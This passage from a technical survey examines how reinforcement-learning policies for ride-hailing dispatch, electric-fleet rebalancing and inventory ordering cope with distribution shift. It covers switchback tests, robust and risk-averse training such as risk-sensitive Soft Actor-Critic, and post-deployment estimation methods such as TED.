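At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, because the new algorithm could move drivers only by giving them trips. Lyft therefore needed time slots of more than four hours and discarded the data around each switch.

Alternating between policies in short time slots can hide a real gain. Suppose a new policy's benefit grows steadily from zero to 2% over three hours and fades at the same rate after the old policy returns. With three-hour slots, the benefit averages 1% under both policies, so the measured difference is zero. In practice, part of the benefit appears at once, so DiDi's three-hour slots did not hide all of the gain, but they may have understated it. Alternating can also overstate a gain if the new policy serves more riders now but leaves cars badly placed for the old policy's next slot.

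Longer slots don't solve the problem of slow reactions. After Uber raised fares, for example, drivers' earnings took two months to settle. In a switchback, the same drivers work under both policies, so they have little chance to adjust their hours to either one. A switchback can therefore show that a policy works with today's drivers and riders, but it reveals little about policy-induced shift. Testing for that shift would require fully adopting the policy in some cities for several months.

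### Recent deployments

DiDi has since deployed policies trained in a simulator. One of them, a neural network used in Brazil, decides whether to hold back a possible match in case a better driver becomes available. It is a contextual bandit, which learns the reward of each decision without planning a sequence. Liu, Wan and Lu, who built the first version, warn in *EXHOLD* (2026) that exploration during training can amplify the simulator's flaws. Exploration means trying actions that the old policy avoided, and the simulator has the least data about those.

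In *ALIGN-HOLD*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced EXHOLD's handmade reward with one learned from the outcomes of past matches. They compared the two versions in five Brazilian cities from May 31 to June 27, 2026, with half-hour slots and about 100,000 requests a day. The learned reward raised the completion rate by 0.57% and driver income by 0.64%, and cancellations after a driver had accepted fell by 2.07%. Completion and income rose in all five cities.

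This is good evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can work in the field. It does not measure how much simulator error reduces performance, because both versions were trained in the same simulator. The half-hour slots are also much shorter than the settling time at Lyft, though the effects of a brief hold may settle faster than drivers' positions do.

Zhang and colleagues at DiDi also checked the simulator by running the old policy in it and comparing the result with a week of real operation. The simulated and real shares of held matches had a correlation of 0.94 across cities and hours. As in inventory control, agreement under the old policy is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate under a new one.

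Another DiDi project shows a larger gap between simulation and reality. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe groups of drivers and riders, which improved predictions of who would accept or cancel. The total value of orders rose by up to 4.35% in simulation but by 0.47% in a 14-day live test. The typical gap may be smaller than this ninefold difference, because 4.35% is the best simulated result.

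### Learning from live data

Lyft and DiDi learned the value of a driver's location from live data, so simulator errors could not distort those values directly. Lyft's estimates also followed a real shift in Miami, rising on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returning to the previous week's level a few days later.

Both companies still used simulators. DiDi used one to tune the weights in its matching score, so errors in the simulator could still affect matches. In City I, the weight on location value rose from 0.57 at the start of the day to 0.99 at the end, because the live estimates improved during the day. DiDi's completion probabilities came from historical records. Lyft used simulators in development but considered them too imperfect for the final evaluation.

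Live learning also can't repair a badly designed model. An early version of Lyft's algorithm left out some complexities of the market and recommended poor matches in many cases.

A company can also deliberately vary its decisions to collect data. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (2026) describes a policy for food delivery at DoorDash that learned from data gathered in a controlled collection before it was tested in a live switchback experiment. The policy combined more orders into shared trips and saved couriers time without making service worse for customers. Such data fills some of the gaps in ordinary records, but the experiments affect real customers and couriers.

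Training a policy entirely through live trial and error would be expensive. In Tresca and colleagues' simulation of Brooklyn, a policy trained from scratch needed over 12,000 steps to match one that had first been trained on recorded data. While catching up, it lost about $98,000 in revenue and spent an extra $1.03 million on empty trips.

Training on records alone has the opposite weakness, because it keeps a policy close to the one that produced the records. Tresca and colleagues trained policies on simulated records from three rebalancing rules, without letting them experiment. None of these policies earned over 2.6% more than the rule it had learned from. The weakest rule earned $49,600, and the best policy trained on its records earned $50,900. A policy that could experiment freely in the simulator earned $56,100.

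## Training a policy to withstand shifts it has not seen

An operator who cannot predict the next shift can still try to train a policy that loses less when one occurs. The four main methods are planning for the worst of several possible environments, penalising uncertain rewards, adding noise to the training data, and rewarding the policy for varying its actions. All four are applied before deployment, after which the policy stays fixed. They differ in how much the operator must specify about the shift in advance.

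### Planning for the worst environment in a set

A robust MDP replaces the single transition rule P with a set 𝒫 of rules that the operator considers possible. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust algorithms, give the standard objective:

max over π of [ min over P ∈ 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

Here J is the expected total reward of policy π when the environment follows P. The best policy is the one with the highest worst-case J within the set.

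The newsvendor in the earlier examples expects a mean demand of 100 and orders 125.6 papers. Suppose the vendor now wants to be ready for a mean of 50, 100 or 150. The order with the lowest worst-case cost is about 146 papers.

| Mean demand | Daily cost of ordering 125.6 | Daily cost of ordering 146 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (as in training) | 35 | 47 |
| 150 | 230 | 97 |
| 50 | 76 | 96 |

The robust order works like insurance, costing 12 more on every ordinary day and saving 133 on a day with high demand. If demand only ever rises, the robust order lowers the average cost when the mean is 150 on more than about 8% of days. The robust calculation uses only the list of possible means, not how often each occurs, so the order depends heavily on what is in the list. If the vendor adds a mean of 200, the robust order rises to about 189 papers and an ordinary day costs 89, two and a half times the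 original 35.

For problems with many steps, the usual robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ min over P ∈ 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) }

The minimum applies separately to each state and action, so the worst case can change at every step. This keeps the equation solvable but makes it pessimistic. For example, a shop owner worried about one lasting jump in demand would train a policy on demand that jumps or collapses each week, whichever is worse at the current stock level.

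Researchers usually build the set from all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, so the distance measure determines which shifts the set contains. *DR-SAC* uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of outcomes differ. In its usual form, the divergence is infinite if the new distribution allows an outcome that was impossible in training. If simulated weekly demand never exceeded 140 units, no KL set, however large, includes a distribution in which weekly demand can reach 250 units.

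The Wasserstein distance instead multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it moves. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 1.5 units can give a 1% chance to a week with demand of 250 units by moving that probability from a demand of 100, because 1% of the 150-unit difference is 1.5. It therefore suits events missing from the records, but the operator has to decide how far apart two situations are.

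### Penalising uncertain rewards

A risk-averse objective needs no list of environments. It lowers the value of a policy whose total reward R varies a lot. One common choice is the entropic risk measure:

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] = E[R] + (β/2) Var[R] + smaller terms

A negative β makes the objective risk-averse, a positive β makes it risk-seeking, and as β approaches zero only the mean remains.

Suppose a car can go to a district where it earns $10 or nothing with equal probability, or to one where it always earns $4. The risky district is worth $5 on average, so an ordinary policy goes there. At β = −0.1, its entropic value is

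−10 × log[ (e⁻¹ + 1)/2 ] = 3.80

and the policy chooses the safe $4. The mean-and-variance formula gives nearly the same answer, 5 − 0.05 × 25 = 3.75. At β = −1, the exact value is 0.69, while the formula gives −7.5, which is less than the car could possibly earn. The approximation only works when β is small compared with the spread of rewards.

Risk aversion is closely related to planning for the worst case. For negative β, the entropic value equals

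min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/|β|) · KL(Q, P) }

where P is the training distribution and Q any alternative. An imaginary opponent may change the odds but pays for every departure from P. In the example, the opponent cuts the chance of earning $10 from 50% to 27%. The mean falls to $2.69, the opponent pays 1.11, and the total is again 3.80.

Risk aversion can help against a shift that makes bad outcomes seen in training more likely, but it may not help against one that introduces new outcomes. If the real chance of a fare in the risky district falls to 30%, the car is better off in the safe district, which always paid $4 in training. But if a road closure halves earnings in the safe district, a risk-averse policy sends the car to the wrong district. The safe district's earnings never varied in training, and the KL penalty rules out outcomes that had zero probability in training.

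### Noisy data and varied actions

The most direct method is to add noise to the training demand. The operator replaces some of it with demand drawn from another distribution, so that the policy trains on unfamiliar situations before deployment. For a fleet, this could mean moving 40% of simulated requests to random parts of the city. The method requires a simulator that the operator can alter and some idea of which alterations are realistic. It also gives the policy no information about which distribution it currently faces, unlike methods that combine varied training with estimation after deployment.

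Entropy regularisation changes the reward instead. It adds αH at each step, where H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9. With α = 1, the best policy under the new reward takes the first action 73% of the time and the second 27%. Excluding the entropy term, it earns 9.73 on average, while always taking the first action earns 10. If a shift makes the first action worthless, the mixed policy still earns about 2.4, while always taking the first action earns nothing.

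| Method | What the operator specifies | What it assumes about the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Robust MDP | A set of environments and its size | The new environment lies in the set |
| Risk aversion | The strength β | The danger already shows up as variation in training |
| Noisy data | The kind and amount of noise | The noise resembles the shift |
| Entropy regularisation | The strength α | Other actions remain useful |

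The last column matters even for methods that seem to require no knowledge of the shift. A designer can choose β or α without describing the shift, but a good value depends on how severe it will be.

### Risk-sensitive Soft Actor-Critic

In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) built entropic risk into soft actor-critic, a widely used DRL algorithm, and compared this approach with noise and entropy regularisation. Their work was motivated by inventory control and ride-hailing, and their examples of shifts include disrupted supply chains and changes in travel after Covid.

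Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) trains an actor, which gives the probability π(a | s) of each action, and a critic, which estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. The algorithm stores past transitions and repeatedly moves Q(s, a) towards a target. Leaving out the entropy bonus, the ordinary target is

y = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

One stored transition gives a noisy version of this target, but the noise averages out over many samples.

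With entropic risk, the average sits inside a logarithm, and the logarithm of a sample is not an unbiased estimate of the logarithm of an average. Enders and colleagues first avoided this problem by learning the exponentiated value Q̄ = exp(βQ). Its Bellman equation is

Q̄(s, a) = E[ exp( βr + βγαH(s′) + γ log Q̄(s′, a′) ) ]

The expectation is now outermost, so single samples are enough to estimate it. The equation is approximate unless γ equals 1, because the derivation treats E[X^γ] as equal to (E[X])^γ. The error is probably minor at the paper's γ of 0.99.

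In training, the policy learned to stand still and earned nothing for every negative β that Enders and colleagues tried. They suspect that learning Q̄ instead of Q caused the instability, and a simple calculation supports this. At β = −1, Q-values of 30 and 40 become about 10⁻¹³ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the network's output is 10⁻⁶ too high in both cases, both convert back to about 14, and the actor can no longer rank the two actions. With β near zero, small errors can reverse the order of two actions because their transformed values are so close. At β = 0.01, for example, Q-values of 30 and 31 become 1.350 and 1.363.

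In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) found the same weakness on a task in which a cart balances a pole. The exponentiated values and the gradients used for learning were almost zero when β was negative and orders of magnitude too large when it was positive.

Enders and colleagues therefore went back to learning Q directly, with the target

y = (1/β) log Σ π(a′ | s′) exp{ β [ r + γ( Q(s′, a′) + αH(s′) ) ] }

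The sum covers all actions available in the next state and is easy to compute when there are only a few. The target uses only the next state stored with the transition. Apart from this target, the algorithm is ordinary SAC, and it needed about as much data and computing time as SAC.

### Where the risk aversion gets lost

Two steps between the objective and the working algorithm are weak. One is the proof that each update improves the policy. The actor's update favours actions with a high average Q, as in ordinary SAC. To show that this also improves the risk-averse objective, Enders and colleagues use the approximation

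E[exp(βX)] ≈ exp(β E[X])

for β close to zero. But the full expansion has another term in the exponent, (β²/2) Var[X], and this is the term that produces the penalty on variance. Without it, the entropic objective is just the mean. The proof therefore shows improvement only at a level of precision where the policy is indifferent to risk.

The two districts give a counterexample to the step in the proof. A policy that chooses with equal probability between actions with Q-values of 10 and 0 has a higher average than one that always takes an action with a Q-value of 4 (5 against 4), but a lower entropic value at β = −0.1 (3.80 against 4). This matters only when a policy randomizes its actions, because always taking the action with the highest Q-value is best under both objectives. Enders and colleagues set α to zero after 800,000 of two million training steps, which encourages the policy to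 always take that action, so the gap in the proof may matter little in practice.

The critic target has a more serious problem. Enders and colleagues acknowledge that a single next state gives a biased estimate, but report that the algorithm works well anyway. They do not discuss the kind of bias, so the answer here is a deduction from their formula.

A critic that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets. If action a can lead to several next states, the critic therefore learns

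Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [ (1/β) log Σ π(a′ | s′) exp{ β [ … ] } ]

The entropic objective requires the average over the next state s′ to be inside the logarithm, but the critic is trained with that average outside it. The critic is therefore risk-averse about the policy's next action but risk-neutral about the environment's next state.

Suppose the next step is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, with β at −0.1 and γ at 1. If the policy's own random choice decides between them, the target is 3.80. If customers decide, half of the stored transitions have a target of 10 and half have a target of 0, so the critic learns 5, as in ordinary SAC. Once the policy always takes the same action in each state, the sum has only one term and the target becomes r + γQ(s′, a′), which has no risk aversion. Demand shifts change what customers do, but the penalty applies mostly to randomness in the policy's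 own actions.

In practice, Enders and colleagues replaced squared error with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight. This change does not restore the missing risk aversion and can push estimates in the opposite direction. If a step is worth 10 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise, the mean is 9 and the entropic value at β = −0.1 is 8.4. The Huber loss with their threshold of 2 gives an estimate of about 9.8, because it underweights the rare 0.

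A smaller flaw is that the algorithm subtracts the highest Q-value before exponentiating, to keep the exponentials from growing too large. This works for positive β, but for negative β the lowest Q-value produces the largest exponential. The error is harmless while the Q-values lie close together. It could contribute to the unstable training the paper reports for strongly negative β, though the paper does not test this.

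Other algorithms keep the uncertainty about the next state. Granados and Pacheco let the network output the logarithm of the exponentiated value but still compare exponentiated values in the loss, rescaling and clipping the gradients so that they neither vanish nor explode. Apart from exploration noise in training, their policy always takes the same action in a given state, so its risk aversion has to come from randomness in the environment. In three simulated robot tasks, it learned to avoid regions with noisy rewards while earning about as much as other risk-averse methods. Granados and Pacheco did not test it under shifted conditions. In *DSAC*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues, the critic instead learns the whole distribution of future reward. This allows any risk measure to be applied, but Enders and colleagues preferred to avoid the extra complexity.

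### The grid experiment

Enders and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid. Items appear at random and vanish after ten steps. A single agent collects them one at a time and takes them to a fixed target cell. Each delivery adds 15 to the reward, each move subtracts 1, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The researchers trained the policies on one spatial distribution of items, then tested them on that distribution and eleven others.

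The score compares each policy with a greedy rule, which always heads for the most profitable item available and needs no training. A score of 100% means the policy beats this rule by as much as ordinary SAC does when trained on the test distribution. If the greedy rule earned 100 and that SAC policy earned 110, a score of 20% would mean earning 102.

| Training method | Average score on the eleven shifted distributions | Effect on the training distribution |
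|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 20% | 100% by definition |
| Risk-averse SAC | up to 53% | Improves, unless β is too strongly negative |
| Entropy regularisation | up to 60% | Worsens as α rises |
| At least 40% of items moved at random | about 60% to 80% | Improves with a little noise, worsens with a lot |

All three methods beat ordinary training under shift by a wide margin, and noise did best. This is not surprising, since the shifted distributions mostly rearranged items among the same 25 cells, and a policy trained with uniform noise has already collected items in every cell. Stronger L2 regularisation, a standard way to keep a network's weights small, did not help. Combining risk aversion with entropy regularisation did not improve on the better of the two.

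The figures are weaker evidence of what an operator would gain. The "up to 53%" result uses β = −2, the value that did best under the shifted distributions among those shown, and an operator choosing β before a shift would not have those results. At strongly negative values of β, training became unstable and performance eventually collapsed. The researchers also ran each setting with only three random seeds and kept the policy that did best on validation data from the training distribution. For noisy data, they averaged policies from three altered datasets, so that result depends less on one lucky run.

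The grid also differs greatly from a real fleet. Enders (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the same study, uses real taxi data only to test a different algorithm, which was designed for scale rather than robustness.

### A surprising gain without any shift

Risk aversion normally lowers performance in ordinary conditions, but here it improved results on the training distribution too. The size of the improvement is unclear. The paper reports that risk aversion improved ordinary SAC's gain over the greedy rule "up to 114 percentage points", which would put its score at 214%. The intended figure is probably 114%, an increase of 14 points.

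Their comparison with entropy regularisation supports the smaller figure. They combined the two test results into one score:

w × (score on the training distribution) + (1 − w) × (average score under shift)

Risk aversion outperformed entropy regularisation whenever w was at least 37%. Under shift, it trailed by about 7 points, 53% to 60%. A tie at w = 0.37 therefore requires risk aversion to lead by about 0.63 × 7 / 0.37, or 12 points, on the training distribution. With a lead of more than 114 points, the tie would have occurred at a w below 6%. The check is not conclusive, because the largest gain may have come at a different β from the one compared here.

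The 37% is the weight an operator puts on ordinary conditions, which could be the share of days on which demand looks as it did in training, if the other days resemble the eleven test distributions. An operator who expects ordinary demand on half of all days would choose risk aversion over entropy regularisation. This comparison excludes noisy data, which did better than both under shift, so it cannot show which of the three methods is best.

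Even a 14-point gain needs explaining, because no policy can have a higher expected reward on a distribution than the best risk-neutral policy for it. Ordinary SAC must therefore have stopped short of that policy. Enders and colleagues suggest that penalising variance makes training converge better. If so, part of the improvement under shift may come from better training rather than caution. That would fit the critic target, which contains little caution about the environment. Repeating the experiment with more seeds and a critic that is risk-averse about the next state would help to separate the two effects.

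### Robust rebalancing of electric taxis

*A Robust and Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Electric Vehicle Rebalancing Method* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies a robust MDP to a fleet. It divides a simulated city into regions and gives each region an agent that sends empty cars and cars with low batteries to neighbouring regions. The goal of the algorithm, called ROCOMA, is to minimise driving while keeping both the ratio of requests to empty cars and the use of chargers even across the city.

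Their set of environments allows a small chance δ of anything happening:

P = (1 − δ) · P_sim + δ · (any distribution over states)

With δ at 5%, the worst case is that the city jumps to its worst possible state in one step out of 20. The robust value of an action is then

r(s, a) + γ(1 − δ) Σ P_sim(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γδ · min V

The last term is the same for every action, so it cannot make the policy prefer a safe move to a fragile one. Only the weight on the future changes, falling from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. Without the fairness requirement, the best robust policy would be the best ordinary policy with a shorter planning horizon, about 17 steps instead of 100. The requirement adds some protection because fairness must also hold in the worst case, which forces the policy to keep a margin.

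He and colleagues built the simulator from records of electric taxis, trained the policies, and then tested them after changing settings such as how the simulator generates requests. The table shows averages over ten tests. A fairness score of zero means perfectly even service, and the policies were meant to keep the score above −500.

| Policy | Distance driven | Fairness | Expired requests | Requests served |
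|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCOMA | 206,000 | −292 | 120 | 99.8% |
| MADDPG, a non-robust DRL algorithm | 194,000 | −680 | 3,460 | 85.1% |
| Optimiser with a fairness limit | 188,000 | −383 | 1,610 | 93.1% |
| Equal split among neighbouring regions | 215,000 | −409 | 69 | 99.7% |
| Random split | 243,000 | −630 | 3,680 | 84.3% |
| No rebalancing | – | −4,318 | 7,640 | 66.9% |

ROCOMA had the best fairness score and clearly served more riders than MADDPG. But a rule that sends a fifth of the cars to each nearby region did almost as well. It met the fairness limit, served nearly all riders and drove only 4% farther than ROCOMA. It may have served slightly more riders than ROCOMA, too. Judging by the other rows, each test had about 23,000 requests, so 120 expired requests would put ROCOMA at 99.5% served, not the reported 99.8%. The optimiser did best on the stated goal of driving least while meeting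 the fairness limit, but it let far more requests expire.

To isolate the effect of robustness, He and colleagues also trained the same networks with the fairness requirement but without optimizing for the worst case. In the changed simulator, ROCOMA drove 19.6% less than this non-robust version and its fairness was 75.8% better. The paper's abstract swaps the two percentages. If ROCOMA's results were the same as in the table, the non-robust version drove about 256,000 and scored about −1,200 on fairness, worse on both measures than splitting the cars at random. Comparing ROCOMA with such a weak policy probably overstates the value of robustness, because poor training could explain that policy's results as easily as the shift could.

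*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Electric Vehicle Balancing for Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (He, Pepin and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that does not use reinforcement learning. It plans for the worst case within a range of demand and vehicle supply estimated from Shenzhen taxi data. This reduced average balancing cost by 14.5% compared with methods that ignored the uncertainty. An operator who can estimate such a range from records may not need a robust neural network.

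### A newer rival for electric fleets

*A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines SAC with a Wasserstein set. The policy decides which cars carry riders, move or charge, and an optimiser then adjusts these decisions to keep batteries, chargers and power lines within their limits. During training, an inner search alters each recorded pattern of demand and travel times to make the fleet's future as bad as possible. The search is subject to a penalty proportional to the distance from the recorded pattern, so small, plausible changes are penalised less than extreme ones.

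Under this set, unlike the one in ROCOMA, a car sent to a district where a small change in demand would leave it idle loses more value than a car sent to a reliably busy one. The result depends on how the distance between demand patterns is defined. Nguyen and colleagues want a move of demand to a neighbouring cell to count as more likely than a move to a distant one, so they use a matrix based on the graph Laplacian, which adds up squared differences between neighbouring cells. With this matrix, a rise in demand shared by a whole district adds little distance. But if the matrix is the ordinary Laplacian, moving one request to an adjacent cell on a hexagonal grid scores 14 and moving it across the city scores 12, so the nearby move counts as less likely, contrary to their aim.

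In a simulator built from New York taxi data, the system earned $1.22 million without ever exceeding the power limit, while the greedy rule and several DRL algorithms earned $0.58 million to $0.70 million. The difference is too large to attribute to robustness alone, since the system also uses a graph network, the optimiser and a different treatment of trip lengths. A direct test would be to switch off only the inner search and compare the two versions with and without a shift in demand.

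No other group seems to have repeated the experiments of Enders and colleagues or of He and colleagues. In the broadest comparison of robust algorithms, which comes mainly from robotics, Chen and colleagues ran 17 of them under 273 kinds of disturbance. The robust algorithms beat ordinary ones on average, but both types got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of shift an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. An operator who expects demand shifts therefore cannot simply pick an algorithm that its developers describe as robust to changes in transitions.

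### The cost when no shift comes

How much performance a robust policy gives up in normal times depends largely on spare capacity. In the two-zone example, the 70/30 placement serves 100 riders normally and 60 after demand reverses. The robust 50/50 placement serves 80 either way. It gives up 20 trips in every normal period to save 20 after a reversal, so it serves more riders on average only if demand is reversed more than half the time. The newsvendor's insurance was worthwhile at 8% because running out cost nine times as much as a leftover paper. With the larger fleet of 140 cars, the robust placement would give up no trips.

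*Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025) describes a fleet with such slack. Under historical demand, the fleet served every request whichever rebalancing policy it used. When the researchers added demand shocks, the share of requests served fell sharply, and the best policy was one with a constraint that kept cars within reach of riders throughout the city. The constraint was meant mainly to make the service fair, but it also made the policy more robust by spreading the cars more evenly. Together with the equal split in He and colleagues' test, this suggests that an operator should try a rule that spreads cars out before turning to robust training.

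Training with noise also has drawbacks. *Learning to Dial-a-Ride* (2026) compares two policies for shared electric vehicles that collect passengers on request, one trained with fixed travel times and energy use and the other with random variation in both. When tested under variation of about 10%, the ordinary policy already coped well. The noise-trained policy kept its batteries fuller and made fewer charging stops (1.11 against 1.50), but it used slightly more vehicles and ran out of them more often (in 11.0% of cases, against 4.8%). The share of completed requests hardly changed, because the system planned each vehicle's route after seeing how the earlier ones had fared, which provided much of the protection that noisy training was supposed to add.

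A policy trained to withstand the wrong kind of shift can also perform worse than one trained without robustness, as the robust battery-swapping policy of Leng and colleagues did once demand stopped depending on its latest value. A retailer can check for such failures before deployment by testing each candidate policy on unchanged demand and on several invented shifts, including some that its training did not anticipate. The test on unchanged demand shows how much performance is lost to robustness when no shift occurs, which the experiments on electric taxis did not report.

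## Estimating and adapting after deployment

After deployment, an operator can estimate what has changed in the market and act on the estimate, instead of relying on a robust policy that follows one rule whatever the market does. The operator can retrain the policy on newer records, feed new estimates to one general policy, use a policy that has learned to adapt from a short history (meta-learning), or keep adjusting the network in small steps.

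| Approach | Data it needs from after the change | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Enough records to outweigh the old ones, often weeks or months | The wait for the next training run |
| New estimates for a general policy | Enough to estimate a few numbers, such as the mean | Old data that remain in the estimate |
| Meta-learning | A short history, if training included similar changes | The first few periods or episodes |
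| Continual small updates | A steady stream of results | The size of each step |

In inventory control, the lead time adds to each of these delays, because a better estimate cannot change orders already on their way.

### Slow detection and chasing noise

Large changes are easy to detect. If the newsvendor's mean demand rises from 100 to 150 papers, with a standard deviation of 20, demand on a typical new day is 2.5 standard deviations above the old mean. If the mean rises only to 110, the vendor needs about 16 days before the average of the new demand is two standard errors above the old mean. This delay costs little, because the old order costs only about 5 a day more than the right one, or 85 over the 16 days. Missing the larger rise for a single day costs 195.

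An alarm set at two standard errors goes off by chance in nearly 5% of checks. A retailer checking 80,000 products would get over 3,600 false alarms each time.

The vendor can do without an alarm and re-estimate the mean every day from the last n days of demand. The best order is then

average of the last n days + 1.28 × 20 × √(1 + 1/n)

where the square root adds a little stock to cover the error in the average. The table compares two values of n, assuming that the vendor observes all demand and knows the standard deviation. The last two columns give the total extra cost while the average catches up.

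| Average over | Cost on an ordinary day | Extra cost after a lasting rise of 50 | Extra cost after one day with 100 additional customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 39 | 310 | 60 |
| 30 days | 36 | 1,900 | 14 |

The four-day average reacts more to noise, which costs about 3.6 a day more than the 30-day average, and it overreacts to the passing shock. But it saves about 1,600 each time demand rises by 50 and stays there, so it is cheaper overall if such rises occur more often than about once every 15 months. A retailer that has a higher overage cost or faces mostly passing shocks would do better with a longer average.

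### Retraining on a schedule

Retraining has the same trade-off. Alibaba retrains DeepStock, its ordering policy, about every six weeks on 90 days of data. If demand changes just after a training run, the next run comes 42 days later, and fewer than half of its records are from after the change. The share rises to 93% at the following run, 12 weeks after the change. DeepStock's stock targets also follow recent demand between runs, so they can adjust to a simple rise in sales before the next retraining. The delay matters more for changes that DeepStock's inputs don't capture, such as a change in the spread of demand.

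A temporary shock stays in the data for just as long. Two weeks of panic buying would affect training for about three months after the buying ended. An operator can exclude those weeks, but only after deciding that the shock was temporary.

### One network for many products

*Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management* (Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues, 2024) introduces Train, then Estimate and Decide (TED), a framework that avoids retraining by giving the network the estimated demand and lead time as inputs. When the estimates change, the network's weights stay the same.

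In the training phase, they repeatedly draw an imaginary product at random, with lost sales and a holding cost of 1 per unit. The other values come from these ranges:

- a penalty of 2 to 100 for each lost sale
- mean demand of 2 to 12 units per period, with a standard deviation of up to twice the mean
- demand cycles of one to seven periods, such as a weekly pattern
- lead times of zero to ten periods, either fixed or random

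For each sampled stock position, a simulator tests up to 16 order quantities by running each one forward many times over 21 periods, then picks the cheapest. The network learns to reproduce that choice from the stock position and the product's parameters. Each of the five training rounds uses five million examples, 100 for each of 50,000 products. The whole process took about 16 hours on five large processors.

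After deployment, the shop estimates the parameters from its own data, enters them into the network and places the order it recommends. The shop must already know its costs, the length of the demand cycle, whether lead times are random and, if so, whether a later order can arrive before an earlier one.

Temizöz and colleagues also trained separate networks for 35 products with known parameters. The general network's costs were 0.2% higher on average. Training the 35 networks took about six hours in total, so training 10,000 would take about ten weeks on the same machines. But this is an unusually slow form of retraining to compare against, since Amazon and Alibaba each train one network on the records of many products.

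*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Optimization with Non-Stationary Uncertain Demand* (Dehaybe, Catanzaro and Chevalier) uses a similar idea, but its network receives a forecast for each coming period. The network trains on erratic, randomly generated demand and then receives realistic forecasts it has never seen. With lost sales and sufficiently long lead times, the network clearly outperformed an approximate dynamic programme that was re-solved every period. The forecasts come from a separate model, which must therefore detect any shift.

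### Kaplan–Meier estimation

To allow for demand hidden by stockouts, TED uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which statisticians developed for survival times, where a study often ends before every patient has died. If dᵤ is the number of weeks with a demand of exactly u, and nᵤ the number of weeks in which sales reached at least u, then

P(D > x) = product over all u ≤ x of (1 − dᵤ / nᵤ)

Suppose a shop sold 80, 90, 100, 100, 110 and 130 units over six weeks, and sold out in the two weeks with sales of 100. Demand in those two weeks was at least 100, but the exact figure is unknown.

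| Demand u | Weeks with sales of at least u | Weeks with a demand of exactly u | Estimated chance of higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 90 | 5 | 1 | 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| 130 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The estimator counts the two incomplete weeks in the first two rows, where they provide information, and then drops them. In effect, this divides their weight equally between 110 and 130, the two higher values that the shop observed. The estimated mean is 108.3 units, compared with 101.7 if sales are treated as demand and 102.5 if the two incomplete weeks are discarded.

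If the shop had also sold out in the week with 130 sales, the estimator would assign a one-third probability to demand of 130 or more, without showing how far above 130 demand might be. The estimator also requires the stock level to be independent of that week's demand, given past data. If a buyer stocks up before a local festival, stock is high in the same weeks as demand, which biases the estimate.

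### Results with known and unknown parameters

Temizöz and colleagues tested the network on 803 simulated products. When the parameters were known and demand was stable, its costs were 0.5% to 0.9% lower than those of a capped base-stock rule, which limits the size of each order. They had tuned the rule separately for each product. When demand followed a cycle, the advantage grew to more than 4%, mainly because the rule kept the same target and cap throughout the cycle.

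The next table shows how much less profit the network made when it had to estimate demand than when it used the true parameters. Each figure is an average over the whole run, which began with no stock and no data.

| Length of run (periods) | Stable demand, revenue 9 per unit | Stable demand, revenue 99 per unit | Seven-period cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
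| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

In the first column, about two-thirds of the loss over 2,000 periods occurs in the first 200, and after that the loss is only about half a percent. But for a shop that orders weekly, 200 periods is nearly four years.

The estimates themselves settle faster than this. In an example with highly variable demand, the estimated mean was close to the true one after about 20 periods. A likely reason for the large early loss is that, until the shop has data, it assumes a demand of 12 units per period, the top of the training range. This assumption protects against empty shelves but can leave a large surplus. If a product actually sells three units per period and has a lead time of ten periods, ordering 12 each period would put about 120 units on the way before the first delivery, enough for 40 periods.

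TED also earned more than the best of six algorithms designed to learn while ordering in 60 of 64 comparisons. It tied one and lost three, all with highly variable demand and a lead time of one period. For some of the six algorithms, there are proven limits on how badly they can do.

Temizöz and colleagues state a theorem that the extra cost shrinks in proportion to the error in the estimates. The proof replaces the true environment with the estimated one, one period at a time, while holding the shop's action fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where a slightly different estimate makes the network choose a very different order. The theorem would also need to assume that orders change smoothly with the estimates. Plots of the network's orders suggest that they often do, but the training doesn't ensure it.

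### Shocks outside the training range

The main tests of TED used products from inside the training range, so they give little evidence about larger shocks. A smaller set of tests went beyond that range. At a mean demand of 13 units, just above the training maximum of 12, the network's costs were 0.4% lower than those of the capped base-stock rule. Costs were about equal at 15 units, and the network's were 6.9% higher at 20. The rule had an advantage because the researchers retuned it for each new level of demand.

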